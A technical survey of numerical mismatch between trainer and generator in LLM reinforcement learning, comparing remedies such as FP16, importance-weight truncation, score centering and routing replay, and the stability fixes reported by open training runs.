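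The trainer processes all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the generator produces them one by one. Each also uses its own kernels, the low-level routines that run on a GPU. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that even a single kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A token's probability can then depend on how many other responses the generator was writing at the same time.

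In the paper's example from Qwen3-8B, a sentence that began "The problem states that", the trainer and generator agreed closely on most tokens. But where the generator wrote "that", the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break, at 56%. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the largest gap in a batch could approach 1 nat, a factor of 2.7.

Rare tokens tend to have the largest gaps. If rounding changes the logit of token $v$ by $\Delta z_v$, then Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) gives the change in the log-probability of token $a$ as

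$$\Delta\log\pi(a)\approx\Delta z_a-\sum_v\pi(v)\,\Delta z_v.$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1% and their logit errors differ by 0.1, the log-probability changes by 0.001 for the likely token and 0.099 for the unlikely one. In Hugging Face's measurements, the gap between trainer and generator was about 50 times as large for rare tokens as for common ones.

### How small gaps add up

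The log-ratio between trainer and generator for a whole response is the sum of the log-probability gaps at each token. If the gaps are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 8,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.01\times\sqrt{8000}\approx0.89$. The two programs' probabilities for a typical response then differ by a factor of about $e^{0.89}\approx2.4$. If all 8,000 gaps had size 0.01 and the same sign, the factor would be $e^{80}$.

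Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but a persistent bias does not. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this bias by splitting the average update at one position into two parts. With $p$ as the trainer's distribution, $q$ as the generator's, $R$ as the reward or advantage and $s=\nabla_\theta\log p(y_t)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

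The signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The drift is zero when the trainer and generator distributions agree, because $\mathbb{E}_p[s]=0$. When they differ and the expected reward is positive, the drift pulls the trainer towards the generator.

Suppose the trainer gives token A a probability of 80%, rounding lowers it to 78% in the generator, and every response earns 1 point. Equal rewards give no reason to change A's probability, but the average gradient for A's logit is $0.78\times0.2-0.22\times0.8=-0.02$, so the update makes A less likely. If rounding again lowers A's probability by two percentage points after the generator receives the new weights, the next update lowers it further.

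Supervised fine-tuning can use text from a different model without this problem, because that model stays fixed and the trainer can learn to match it. In RL, the generator changes along with the trainer. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which reduces drift but does not remove it. Advantages average to zero over a group, but not at every position, since a promising partial response has a positive expected advantage.

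### A run with no mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether mismatch alone can ruin a run, using VeXact, a generator built so that its token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and kernels that sum in the same order at every batch size.

The team compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used generator, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Training made one update per batch and did not clip the probability ratio, so neither staleness nor clipping could affect the result.

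| Generator | Training reward | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before its decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after its decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined, while the VeXact run kept improving. The team changed only the generator, so this is strong evidence that mismatch can cause a collapse, although the comparison used one random seed. A similar test on a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model also favoured VeXact. All the experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show how often mismatch causes collapses on other tasks.

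### A failure that the KL estimate missed

The team then trained the smaller model with GRPO, making four updates per batch. GRPO needs each token's old probability for its ratio. The trainer can recompute this probability or use the value the generator recorded during sampling.

Both versions failed with vLLM. In the version that used recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. In the version that used the generator's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93. Further tests with two other seeds, another dataset and a Llama model also favoured VeXact.

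In the version with recomputed probabilities, the KL estimates between the current and old policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. These estimates compare two probabilities that both come from the trainer, so they leave out the gap between the trainer and the generator. In the version without recomputation, the KL estimates rose noticeably.

The harmful change depended on the sign of the advantage. The team measured the difference between each token's contribution to the loss and what it would be at a ratio of 1, $-(\rho_t-1)\hat A_t$. With recomputed probabilities, this difference separated by the sign of the advantage and shifted more for tokens with negative advantages.

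KL can be tiny even when such a bias is present. Suppose a token with an advantage of +1 has a ratio of 0.98 and one with an advantage of −1 has a ratio of 1.02. Each adds 0.02 to the loss, but the average of either k1 or k3 over the two tokens is only 0.0002. When ratios are close to 1, the loss grows in proportion to their distance from 1, while KL grows with the square of that distance. KL also doesn't depend on the advantage. Plotting the mean ratio separately for positive and negative advantages would reveal the pattern.

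Using the generator's probabilities corrects the denominator of the ratio, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's probabilities, so an update can make a token more likely in the trainer and less likely in the generator. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one token can move another the wrong way even without mismatch.

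### Phantom clipping

Hugging Face found a different failure when the trainer computed in FP32 and the generator in BF16. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write the shortest possible response, with a reward of minus the length. After 100 steps the reward was still close to −100, while a run with matching formats had improved from −109 to −20.

Hugging Face split the log-ratio into $\alpha$, the change in the policy as computed in BF16, and $\beta$, the gap due to the trainer's different format. If $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.25$, the ratio is $e^{0.25}=1.28$. This exceeds the usual limit of 1.2, so a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient even though its probability hasn't changed. Hugging Face calls this *phantom clipping*. At step 3, 13.5% of tokens were clipped when the formats differed, compared with 1.0% when they matched.

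The most informative test left $\beta$ in the ratio but raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 10, which practically disabled clipping, and the model learned. It also learned when the trainer switched to BF16 arithmetic, and when a learning rate ten times higher let real changes exceed the gap. The task is simple and the runs were short, so disabling clipping may be less safe on a harder task.

Matching the formats should come before raising the precision of either one. Storing the trainer's weights in BF16 is a separate mistake. At a weight of 1, BF16 values are at least 0.0039 apart, so an update of 0.000001 is always lost to rounding. Hugging Face's run with BF16 weights also failed at a learning rate of 0.000001. Trainers usually keep the weights in FP32 so that small updates accumulate, and use BF16 for the arithmetic.

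### FP16 instead of BF16

BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats. BF16 uses 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision, while FP16 uses 5 and 10. Values just above 1 are therefore eight times closer together in FP16, but its largest possible value is about 65,500, compared with $3.4\times10^{38}$ for BF16.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical range matters less in RL because pretraining has already settled the scale of the weights. Small gradients can still round to zero in FP16. The standard solution is to multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the update.

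They tested training methods on problems the model could already sometimes solve. They sampled 40 responses to each problem in the MATH dataset from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A method passes if its training accuracy rises above a high threshold, such as 95%. Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses each, and the trainer made four updates per batch.

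| Format and method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% in verl, 84% in the Oat library | collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with token-level truncation | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with sequence-level masking | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | stable |

Once the trainer and generator both used FP16, the methods performed almost identically. Their best AIME 2024 score was 39%, compared with 34% for the stable BF16 run. FP16 also improved stability or learning speed in larger models, including a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

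Qi and colleagues also tried a BF16 trainer with an FP32 generator. Training was fully stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. This seems to contradict Hugging Face's result, where using different formats for the trainer and generator prevented learning. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues' definition of GRPO takes both probabilities in the clipped ratio from the trainer, so a gap between trainer and generator can't cause phantom clipping.

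### Correcting the gap with importance weights

A trainer can correct for the gap by multiplying each token's gradient by its importance weight $w_t$, the trainer's probability for the token divided by the generator's. If the trainer gives a token 1% and the generator gives it 0.1%, the token appears a tenth as often as it would if the trainer were generating, so its weight is 10. Such large weights make the gradient noisy. *Truncation* caps them at a limit $C$. With $C=2$, this token's weight falls from 10 to 2. *Masking* drops the token from the gradient. Both methods reduce noise but restore some of the bias.

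Token-level weights also don't correct for how earlier gaps change the contexts the generator reaches. A sequence-level weight, the product of all the token weights, does correct for this but is much noisier. In the example with gaps of 0.01 over 8,000 tokens, the effective sample size falls to about 45% of the number of responses, and with gaps of 0.02 it falls to 4%. If the sequence weights follow the pattern in the 0.01 case, masking responses with weights above $C=3$ removes about 5% of responses, which carry 22% of the total weight.

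This explains why FP16 made plain importance weights practical. Qi and colleagues measured a sequence-level mismatch about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. Dividing the example's log-ratio by 24 would raise the effective sample size to 99.9%.

Another method, trust-region masking, drops a whole response if its accumulated mismatch exceeds a limit. VeXact's GRPO experiments compared two measures of this mismatch. The first was the difference between the trainer and the generator at the same old weights. The second was the difference between the current trainer and the old generator, which also included what the policy had learned since sampling. Masking by the first measure gave higher rewards. The second can discard responses merely because training has made progress.

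The combination that came closest to VeXact used the first measure and truncated token weights at 2. Truncation limited the effect of isolated extreme tokens, while rejection removed responses with many smaller gaps. Using k1 or k3 to measure the mismatch made little difference.

The paper's formula adds k3 over all tokens and rejects a response if the total exceeds 0.001. A gap of 0.01 on each of 8,000 tokens gives a total of 0.4, so this rule would reject nearly every long response. The limit makes more sense as an average per token, which would be 0.00005 in this example. Anyone copying this setup may want to check how the program applies the limit.

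Importance weights also don't remove what Qi and colleagues call a deployment gap. Training improves the probabilities the trainer computes, but users receive text from an inference engine like the generator. This may partly explain why the stable BF16 run scored below FP16.

### Removing drift directly

Marek and Ryabinin's *score centering* subtracts the average gradient that the mismatch produces:

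$$\tilde s=s-\mathbb{E}_q[s].$$

In the two-token example, the average was −0.02. Subtracting it changes the gradient for A's logit from 0.20 to 0.22 when the generator samples A, and from −0.80 to −0.78 when it samples B. The new average is $0.78\times0.22-0.22\times0.78=0$, so a constant reward no longer changes the policy. Unlike an importance weight, the correction doesn't depend on which token the generator sampled.

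An exact calculation needs the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Storing these for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. The method therefore stores only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimates the rest from the trainer's distribution. This approximation worked as well as the exact calculation and added less than 1% to the running time.

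Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch unusually severe so that failures would appear quickly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics while the generator used fewer and fewer bits. Some settings reduced the number of bits only in the *KV cache*, where the generator stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Generator | No correction | Token-level truncation | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
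| 8-bit floating point | stable, 58% training accuracy | similar | similar |
| 4-bit floating-point KV cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer KV cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Score centering had a clear advantage only in the harshest setting. Marek and Ryabinin use these short tests as a substitute for long runs with milder mismatch, arguing that drift accumulates. Their experiments with artificial noise partly support this, since runs with larger mismatch collapsed earlier. But the experiments do not show that score centering would outperform truncation in a long run with an ordinary BF16 generator.

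### Why the mismatch grows, and whether a lower learning rate is enough

The gap often widens during training, even though the rounding rules stay the same. Qi and colleagues found that it grew before every collapse, until some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other. But a widening gap alone doesn't prove that a run is failing. In Hugging Face's successful runs with the gap removed from the ratio, the average gap reached 9 nats as the policy put almost all its probability on the end token, leaving every other token rare.

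*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing gap between trainer and generator to a bias in the objective. When the generator samples some tokens too often and others too rarely, training also rewards a correlation between a token's contribution to the objective and its numerical error. Token-level truncation slowed the gap's growth in the paper's 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, as this explanation predicts, but did not stop it.

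They also found that the gap grew faster each time they tightened clipping, lowering the upper limit of the probability ratio from 1.28 to 1.24 and then to 1.20. Clipping changes which tokens receive a gradient, so it can bias the objective too. But lowering the limit also tends to reduce entropy, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, treat the mismatch as an optimisation problem. Their Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed around step 300, when the mismatch also rose. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small but slowed early learning. They therefore start at the higher rate and halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value.

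The interval depends on a sudden rise in response length, from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000. Numerical errors can accumulate more over longer responses, and the paper's upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length. Tripling the length raises this bound ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rise came near step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the rise came near step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. Zhang and colleagues recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the rise occurs. They derived this factor from the same two models, so it needs to be tested on others.

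The schedule does more than spread the same updates over more steps. With an interval of 204 steps, the total learning rate through step 408 equals that of 306 steps at the full rate, slightly more than the constant-rate run had accumulated when it collapsed. Something else, such as less gradient noise, must therefore explain why the run stays stable well beyond step 408.

According to the paper's theory, when the learning rate is small, useful progress and the effect of a biased gradient are both proportional to the rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to its square. Lowering the rate therefore reduces the damage from noise relative to progress, but not the effect of the bias. If drift causes the collapse, as Marek and Ryabinin argue, a lower rate would slow the drift without removing it.

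### Where the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues contradict the FP16 study by Qi and colleagues on two points. Zhang's FP16 run collapsed much like the BF16 one. Token-level truncation was also the only importance-weight correction they tried that prevented collapse, whereas in Qi's experiments truncation failed and sequence-level masking worked.

Differences between the experiments could explain this. Zhang and colleagues trained a base model on about 13,000 problems, with one update per batch and weights capped at 2. Qi and colleagues trained a model that could already reason on their 1,460 solvable problems, with four updates per batch and weights capped at 3 for masking. The FP16 results could also differ if the trainer or the generator still used BF16, so anyone repeating the test should check both.

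Opposite changes to the learning rate also worked in two cases because the failures were different. Hugging Face's run stalled because a numerical gap blocked gradients before the policy had learned anything, and a learning rate ten times higher fixed it. Zhang and colleagues' run learned well for hundreds of steps before the gap and the gradient noise grew, and they prevented a collapse by lowering the rate.

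| Remedy | Best evidence | Main doubt or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise-matched programs | prevented collapse when only the generator changed | slower kernels and more engineering |
| FP16 in both programs | 99% on solvable problems, and gains on several larger models | one FP16 run collapsed; very large models may exceed its range |
| Token-level truncation | held in Zhang and colleagues' runs | failed in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs |
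| Sequence-level masking | stable in BF16 on solvable problems | slow learning, lower final scores |
| Truncation with trust-region masking | closest to VeXact | discards data; limits need tuning |
| Score centering | best under the most severe quantisation | little advantage under mild mismatch |
| Learning-rate decay | stabilised two models, also in FP16 | does not remove bias; timing rests on two models |

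Matching the programs has the best causal evidence because it removes the mismatch without changing the rest of training, but it is also the hardest remedy to adopt. Fixed summation orders make kernels slower, although VeXact's developers cite newer kernels that reduce the slowdown. FP16 is much simpler to try, and the evidence for it comes from more models than the evidence for learning-rate decay.

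### Stale data

Even when the trainer and generator match perfectly, the trainer may learn from responses generated by an outdated policy. This happens when the trainer makes several updates per batch, and asynchronous systems add to it by letting the generator keep writing during updates. In agent tasks, some episodes take minutes and others take hours or days, so a batch can mix responses of very different ages. Different parts of one long response can also come from different versions of the policy.

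The ratio between the current trainer and the program that wrote a token splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\theta}^{\mathrm{train}}}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}^{\mathrm{gen}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta}^{\mathrm{train}}}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}^{\mathrm{train}}}}_{\text{staleness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}^{\mathrm{train}}}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}^{\mathrm{gen}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

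If the factors are 1.15 and 1.10, their product is about 1.27, so a clip at 1.2 removes the gradient of a token with a positive advantage even though neither factor exceeds the limit alone. Logging the factors separately shows which one is growing. An asynchronous trainer may no longer have the old weights needed to separate them, so Hugging Face approximated the separation with an extra pass using the current weights in the generator's number format.

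The VeXact experiments help separate the effects of mismatch and staleness. The matched GRPO run stayed stable with four updates per batch, so staleness of up to three updates was not enough to make it collapse. The vLLM run with the mixture-of-experts model declined with only one update per batch, so mismatch was harmful there even without staleness.

Marek and Ryabinin tested much greater staleness. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle that combines given numbers to reach a target, and sent new weights to the generator only every 64 steps. Runs using the clipping rules from PPO and DAPO did not collapse with this delay, but they did when the generator used 8-bit integers.

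Clipping suits stale data because the probability ratios change through learning, which tends to move them in the direction the advantage favours. Rounding differences between the trainer and the generator also change the ratios, but in ways unrelated to the advantage. Clipping may then block useful gradients, and it does not remove the mismatch.

Combining score centering with truncated or masked importance weights worked best for stale data. Score centering alone removes drift, but it still measures the relation between tokens and rewards on the old policy's samples. The weights partly correct that sampling distribution. The earlier comparison found that a KL penalty can also help with stale data, depending on the estimator and its placement. The 64-step delay is deliberately extreme, so it gives little indication of the maximum staleness an ordinary run can tolerate.

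### Ratios for whole responses

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), developed by Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\rho_t\right).$$

The exponent $1/|y|$ turns the product of the token ratios into their geometric mean. Without it, the ratio for a long response could become enormous. Because the mean stays close to 1, GSPO needs very narrow limits, which Dong and colleagues set at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. These limits still allow the probability of an 8,000-token response to fall to 9% of its old value or rise about 25-fold.

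A token with a ratio of 3 would exceed an ordinary token-level clip. In an 8,000-token response, it changes GSPO's average ratio by only 0.00014, so the token keeps its gradient. If the average crosses the limit in the direction favoured by the advantage, every token in the response loses its gradient. In Dong and colleagues' runs, the logged clip ratio was 8.5% to 15.3% for GSPO and below 0.4% for token-level clipping.

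Although GSPO clipped more, its mismatch did not grow abnormally as it did with token-level clipping. Qi and colleagues also found that GSPO lasted longer in BF16 than GRPO with token-level truncation, but they count it among the methods that eventually collapse. GSPO makes the response to staleness less erratic, but it does not correct the trainer–generator gap because it takes both probabilities in its ratio from the trainer.

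### When the programs choose different experts

Mixture-of-experts models make both problems worse because choosing an expert is an all-or-nothing decision. In each expert layer, a small network called the router scores the experts, and the token passes only through those with the highest scores. If two experts compete for the last place with scores of 0.501 and 0.500, both scores round to 0.5 in BF16, and a tiny numerical difference can decide which expert the model uses. The trainer and generator may then run the same token through different weights, and the probabilities they assign to it can differ by much more than an ordinary rounding error.

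Staleness causes the same kind of jump. A small weight update may reverse the order of two nearly equal scores and send a token to a different expert, which can sharply change the token's probability ratio. GSPO reduces the influence of such jumps by averaging over the response.

*Routing replay* removes the disagreement over experts. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones when it recomputes the token's probability. Some mismatch remains because of rounding differences inside the experts and in the rest of the model. Replay also has a drawback with stale data, since the trainer may evaluate a token with experts that its updated router would no longer choose.

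The benefit of replay probably depends on the size of the remaining mismatch and the length of the responses. Marek and Ryabinin's 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model remained stable for 800 steps with an 8-bit generator and no replay or other correction. In the VeXact experiments, a closely related model declined after about 280 steps with vLLM. Responses in those experiments could reach 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short sequences, so routing differences and rounding errors had fewer tokens over which to accumulate.

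## Which fixes did open training runs report, and how well were they tested?

Developers of open models usually combine several fixes and report that together they kept a run stable, so readers have to work out which ones mattered. The strongest evidence is a controlled ablation, which changes one setting and keeps everything else the same. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things may have changed between the failed run and the repaired one. A team's statement that a change helped, without a comparison, is weaker still.

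### DAPO's five changes

Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, lists 13 recent methods that at least three of seven open-source training frameworks include. Four of them come from *DAPO*, whose team published the AIME 2024 score after each addition to its recipe:

| Configuration | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + leaving cut-off responses out of the loss | 36 | 6 |
| + upper clip limit of 1.28 | 38 | 2 |
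| + graded penalty for very long responses | 41 | 3 |
| + averaging the loss over tokens | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

Each score is an average over 32 attempts at 30 problems. Sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points in the difference between two scores. The gains of 6 and 8 points clearly exceed that, but the three smaller gains may be partly or entirely due to chance. That figure excludes variation between training runs with different random seeds, and DAPO reports no repeat runs. The two changes to how long responses are handled together add 9 points, slightly more than dynamic sampling.

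### Averaging the loss over tokens or over responses

GRPO averages the loss within each response first and then across responses. DAPO averages over all tokens in the group at once. With $\ell_{i,t}$ as the loss at one token, the two versions are

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

Suppose a group contains a correct response of 500 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong one of 4,000 tokens with an advantage of −1. Averaging by response gives each token in the correct response a weight of 0.001 and each token in the wrong one a weight of −0.000125. Averaging by token changes these weights to 0.00022 and −0.00022, which increases the penalty on each token in the wrong response by 78%.

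DAPO aimed for this effect because very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. It describes the rise in entropy and length under response averaging as unhealthy. Token averaging added only 1 point, but DAPO reports that it made training more stable. Token averaging also has theoretical support, since the gradient of the mean reward adds up the contributions of all tokens in a response without dividing by its length.

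Two later tests found problems with token averaging. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Token averaging produced longer responses that were not necessarily more accurate. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which trains tool-using agents from one response per prompt, changed only the averaging method. With token averaging, responses grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, the share cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%, and the model made fewer tool calls. Averaging by response kept both reward and tool use steady.

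These results need not conflict. Averaging by response favours shorter correct responses, but it also favours longer wrong ones because it spreads the same penalty over more tokens. Its net effect on length depends on how often the policy succeeds and whether its correct responses are longer than its wrong ones, so neither kind of averaging is safer in every run.

### Handling cut-off responses

A response that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so a checker marks it wrong. DAPO's team objected that this penalises sound reasoning merely for being long. Their first remedy was to *mask* these responses, which means leaving their tokens out of the loss. The second was a penalty that grows near the limit:

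$$R_{\mathrm{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & |y|>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

A response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 points. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so a correct response just short of the limit still scores about 0, more than any wrong response. DAPO's final loss formula contains no mask, so it is unclear whether the team kept masking after adding the penalty.

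*ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, compared runs with and without a mask. The unmasked run peaked and then collapsed. Disagreement between trainer and generator probably did not cause the collapse, because the effective sample size stayed at 0.95 or above and their log-probabilities became more correlated as the reward fell. In the reported run on one codebase, LAPS, reward rose from 0.427 to 0.828, and the share of episodes that ran out of budget fell from 39.5% to 6.6%.

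Masking had the opposite effect in a run that Verma describes in *What Broke & Why*. Many of the model's responses needed to be long and hit the length limit, so the mask discarded most of the batch. The reward went flat, and nothing in the loss showed why. If 70% of responses are cut off, a group of eight keeps 2.4 on average, and about a quarter of groups keep at most one. Verma recommends raising the limit instead. His chapter gives no figures for the run, so the only evidence is his account.

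In the ScienceIDE run, about 60% of episodes finished within budget from the start, which may explain why masking worked there. But masking still removes the direct penalty for failing to finish, so unfinished responses can become more common. In Zhou and colleagues' coding run, the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. Practitioners who use a mask should check that the share of masked responses falls during training.

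### Four problems in MiniMax-M1

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes several failures in training a 456-billion-parameter model that combines standard attention with a variant that needs less compute. In one, long reasoning hardly developed under GRPO, and the team used ablations to trace the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a turn in the reasoning, had low initial probabilities. After the first update on a batch, their probability ratios tended to exceed the upper limit, so they contributed nothing to the remaining updates.

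The team's method, CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation), limits the ratio but keeps the gradient. Each token contributes

$$\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the limit is 1.28 and a token has a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1, PPO's gradient for the token is zero, while CISPO's is 1.28 times the gradient of the token's log-probability. CISPO thus limits the weight on the token's gradient in each update but still lets the token's probability rise further.

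In a test on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's training data, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps. The test compares the methods directly, but Qwen2.5-32B lacks M1's unusual attention layers. On M1, the team found DAPO's higher clip limit less effective and mentions that M1's training used 16 rounds of updates per batch. DAPO also makes 16 updates per batch, so the number of updates alone cannot explain the difference.

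The second failure was that the reward did not increase. The team plotted each token's probability in the trainer against its probability in the generator and found a correlation of only about 0.9. They checked each layer and found the main source of error in the output layer, where some internal values were very large. Computing that layer in FP32 raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward then increased. Although this is a before-and-after comparison, it is convincing because the team measured the suspected cause as well as the result.

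Third, training could fail to converge with verl's default AdamW settings. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient plus a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default. Most of M1's gradients were below $10^{-14}$. For a steady gradient of $10^{-14}$, the constant shrinks the update to a millionth of the learning rate. The team lowered the constant to $10^{-15}$, which would raise that update to 91% of the learning rate. They also averaged squared gradients over about 20 updates instead of about 1,000, because successive gradients were only weakly related. The arithmetic supports the first change, but the report contains no ablation of either.

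Finally, difficult prompts sometimes led to long, repetitive responses with large gradients. Repetition makes the next token very predictable, so the program now stops a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. Ordinary text should rarely trigger this rule. If each token independently had a 99% chance of passing the threshold, the chance of 3,000 in a row passing would be about one in 12 trillion. Copying a long table could still trigger it. The team says the rule prevents instability and speeds up generation, but doesn't compare runs with and without it.

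### Favoured fixes that did not hold

Verma made five attempts to control entropy while training a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, the responses within each group became alike, and learning stalled. The next two versions added a constant entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus coefficient was small, and the text became incoherent when it was large. A coefficient that worked at step 50 could be too weak by step 200.

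The fourth version raised the upper clip limit, as DAPO does. Entropy stayed healthy for a few hundred steps and then collapsed. Verma warns that the fix would look successful in a test that ended before the collapse.

The fifth version used Clip-Cov together with an upper clip limit of 1.28. Entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts and was drifting from about 0.73 towards 0.64 at step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 points on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. However, entropy also stayed up in his run without Clip-Cov, so the results are better evidence that the whole configuration works than that Clip-Cov kept entropy up.

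Earlier in the project, Verma gave partial credit for answers, changed how GRPO normalises advantages and lengths, and added dynamic sampling. Together these changes stopped the collapse, but the agent still had not learned to search when it should, and answered from memory instead.

### Reports with less testing

*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, adopts several of DAPO's changes: a higher upper clip limit, token averaging within each group and the removal of uniform groups. It also drops the KL penalty, both for DAPO's reason and to avoid running a second model. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical model, gives almost the same two reasons for dropping the penalty and cites earlier papers for its other changes. *Gazal-R1* shows that the idea spread, but adds little independent evidence that it works.

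The Ring-1T team traced a plateau to growing disagreement between trainer and generator, and masked the affected tokens. According to Pan, they also tried truncating the importance weights but did not keep that change. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses masking, and Ring-1T's successor uses a variant with a different test for deciding which tokens to drop.

DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the KL term, and Hugging Face's TRL now applies the same correction whenever the KL penalty is enabled. DeepSeek also makes the trainer reuse the generator's choice of experts. Pan classes this as a variant of routing replay, a method from a separate paper.

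*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) examines masking, adaptive entropy control and the removal of the KL loss in separate studies, and concludes that early entropy collapse generally goes with worse performance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by contrast, uses well-established training methods and attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and environments. That claim concerns benchmark scores, so it does not show that the choice of algorithm is unimportant for stability.

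| Run | Failure or signal | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | early entropy collapse, gibberish in long responses | five changes | cumulative ablation in one order |
| MiniMax-M1 | rare tokens lost to clipping | CISPO | direct comparison on another model |
| MiniMax-M1 | flat reward, mismatched probabilities | FP32 output layer | before and after |
| MiniMax-M1 | no convergence, tiny gradients | AdamW settings | statement |
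| MiniMax-M1 | long repetitive responses | early stopping | statement |
| FlashREINFORCE | longer responses, more cut off | averaging by response | controlled ablation |
| ScienceIDE | reward peaked, then collapsed | masking cut-off responses | comparison of runs |
| Verma | flat reward with masking | higher length limit | statement |
| Verma | entropy collapsed or exploded | Clip-Cov and higher clip limit | successive versions |
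| Magistral | large drift despite the penalty | no KL penalty | statement |
| Ring-1T | plateau, growing mismatch | masking mismatched tokens | compared with truncation, according to Pan |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | biased KL gradient | corrected KL term | derivation and statement |

### Where the recipes agree and disagree

Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Four of the models were trained without the KL penalty, and three were trained with the loss averaged over tokens. Two used dynamic sampling, and another used a variant of it. Four reports mention none of the 13 widely adopted methods, in two cases because the models predate most of them.

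Wide adoption is weak evidence that a method works. TRL added GSPO three days after its paper appeared, and four other frameworks added it within a week, too soon for much independent testing.

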